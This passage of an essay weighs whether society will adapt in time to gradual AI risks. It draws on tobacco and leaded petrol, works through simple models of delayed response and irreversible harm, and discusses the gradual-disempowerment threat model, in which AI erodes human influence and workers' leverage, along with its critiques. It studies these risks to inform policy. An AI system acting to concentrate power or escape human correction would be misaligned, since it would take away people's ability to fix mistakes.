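The two have become more guarded about how well governments will adapt. In the May essay, they call policy on resilience so far "underwhelming" and say that, for cyberattacks, they do not expect a smooth transition by default. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at ICML in July, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. Narayanan still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but expects jobs to change radically.

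*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI may be unlike past technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. This matters especially for creeping risks. Slow adoption is a good answer to someone who fears a sudden collapse in employment, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who already assume that AI spreads gradually.

### Tobacco and leaded petrol

Having time to react helps only if people use it. In 1950, British and American studies linked smoking to lung cancer. The US Surgeon General issued a report on smoking in 1964, and cigarette advertising on American television and radio ended in 1971. Lung-cancer death rates among American men kept rising until about 1990, because the disease takes decades to develop. Tobacco companies spent much of that time encouraging doubt about the evidence.

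The response to leaded petrol was slower still. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the next year. Newspapers covered the deaths, so the public knew of a specific event, with identifiable victims and a company to blame. A federal committee nevertheless found no good grounds for a ban. The government began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. The deaths had drawn attention to the danger in the factory rather than the slow harm to everyone who breathed exhaust fumes. The chatbot lawsuits may similarly fail to address gradual dependence.

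Both cases also show that a late response can work. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Children who already had brain damage from lead did not get the same benefit.

### What an eight-year delay costs

The cost of delay depends on how fast the harm grows. If it doubles at regular intervals,

size when people act = size at the first clear evidence × 2^(delay / doubling time)

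If people take eight years to respond, a harm that doubles every eight years will be twice as large when they act, and one that doubles every two years will be sixteen times as large. Cutting the delay to four years reduces these multiples to 1.4 and 4, so acting sooner matters most against fast-growing harms.

Real harms do not necessarily grow by doubling. The employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations has lately grown by about 4.4 percentage points a year, more slowly than before. As an illustration of delay rather than a forecast, another eight years at that rate would bring the gap to about 54%, nearly three times its size in June 2026.

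Whether people can undo a harm matters as much as how fast it grows. Suppose two harms start at a size of 1, and people act after eight years. The first doubles every two years until people act, then halves every year. The second doubles every eight years, and action stops its growth but cannot reverse it.

| | Fast but reversible | Slow but permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Size when people act | 16 | 2 |
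| Size 10 years later | 0.02 | 2 |
| Total harm by then | 66 | 32 |
| Total harm 40 years after people act | 66 | 92 |

A total of 1 means one year of harm at its original size. The fast harm looks far worse for decades, but the slow harm's total passes the fast harm's about 27 years after people act and keeps growing.

Someone who is 90% sure that society will adapt can reasonably pay little attention to a harm that a later government could undo. The same confidence is a much weaker reason for inattention if the other 10% is a chance of permanent loss. Dependence on AI is not permanent in itself, because people can relearn a forgotten skill as long as they still have teachers and chances to practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that dependence need not lead to disempowerment.

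### Losing the power to correct mistakes

Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could make the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". They argue that even cruel governments relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. The reforms that Acemoglu and Johnson describe also depended on workers whom employers could not easily replace. If AI can do the work, a strike puts much less pressure on employers.

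The damage could begin before AI can do a job. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon make worthless. That would leave fewer skilled people and give firms another reason to automate. Some people would lose the means to adapt because they had expected AI to replace them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, argues that much of the work could wait because people will understand a gradual risk better as it unfolds and respond more effectively than they could today, perhaps with AI's help. The notes also object that people would still own companies and land after wages disappeared, so a few people would probably end up with most of the power, and everyone losing it would be much less likely.

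Waiting is reasonable while people can still reverse the change, provided somebody is watching for the point at which they no longer can. But if power becomes concentrated, the people best able to respond will be those who gained from the change, and everyone else could understand the problem and still be unable to fix it.

Jedlička doubts that things would get that far, because the scenario assumes uninterrupted AI progress, whereas real technologies develop in societies that can obstruct them. Another critique, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions how well institutions served people in the first place. If institutions were already responding poorly to people's needs, society is less able to correct its mistakes than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

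### Which warnings people remember

Both sides choose their historical cases partly by how they ended. Optimists remember alarms that came to nothing, including some where the alarm led people to prevent the harm. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, so it shows that people can adapt but is weak evidence that they need not worry. The list of past disasters also can't include one that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to record it. Every past adjustment to new machines took place in an economy that needed human workers, so none can show what would happen in an economy that did not.

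Pessimists have the opposite problem. Tobacco and leaded petrol are famous because governments acted late, but few people remember the chemicals that regulators refused to approve. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that society can no longer consistently absorb technological shocks, citing social media and junk food. To establish this, they would also need to count the shocks that society absorbed.

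One of Schubert's readers suggested collecting a representative sample of warnings to see how they turned out. Researchers could take every hazard that newspapers warned about in, say, 1960, 1970 and 1980, and record for each whether the harm arrived, how long people took to act and how much of the damage they could undo. The sample would still leave out slow harms that nobody noticed in time to warn about.
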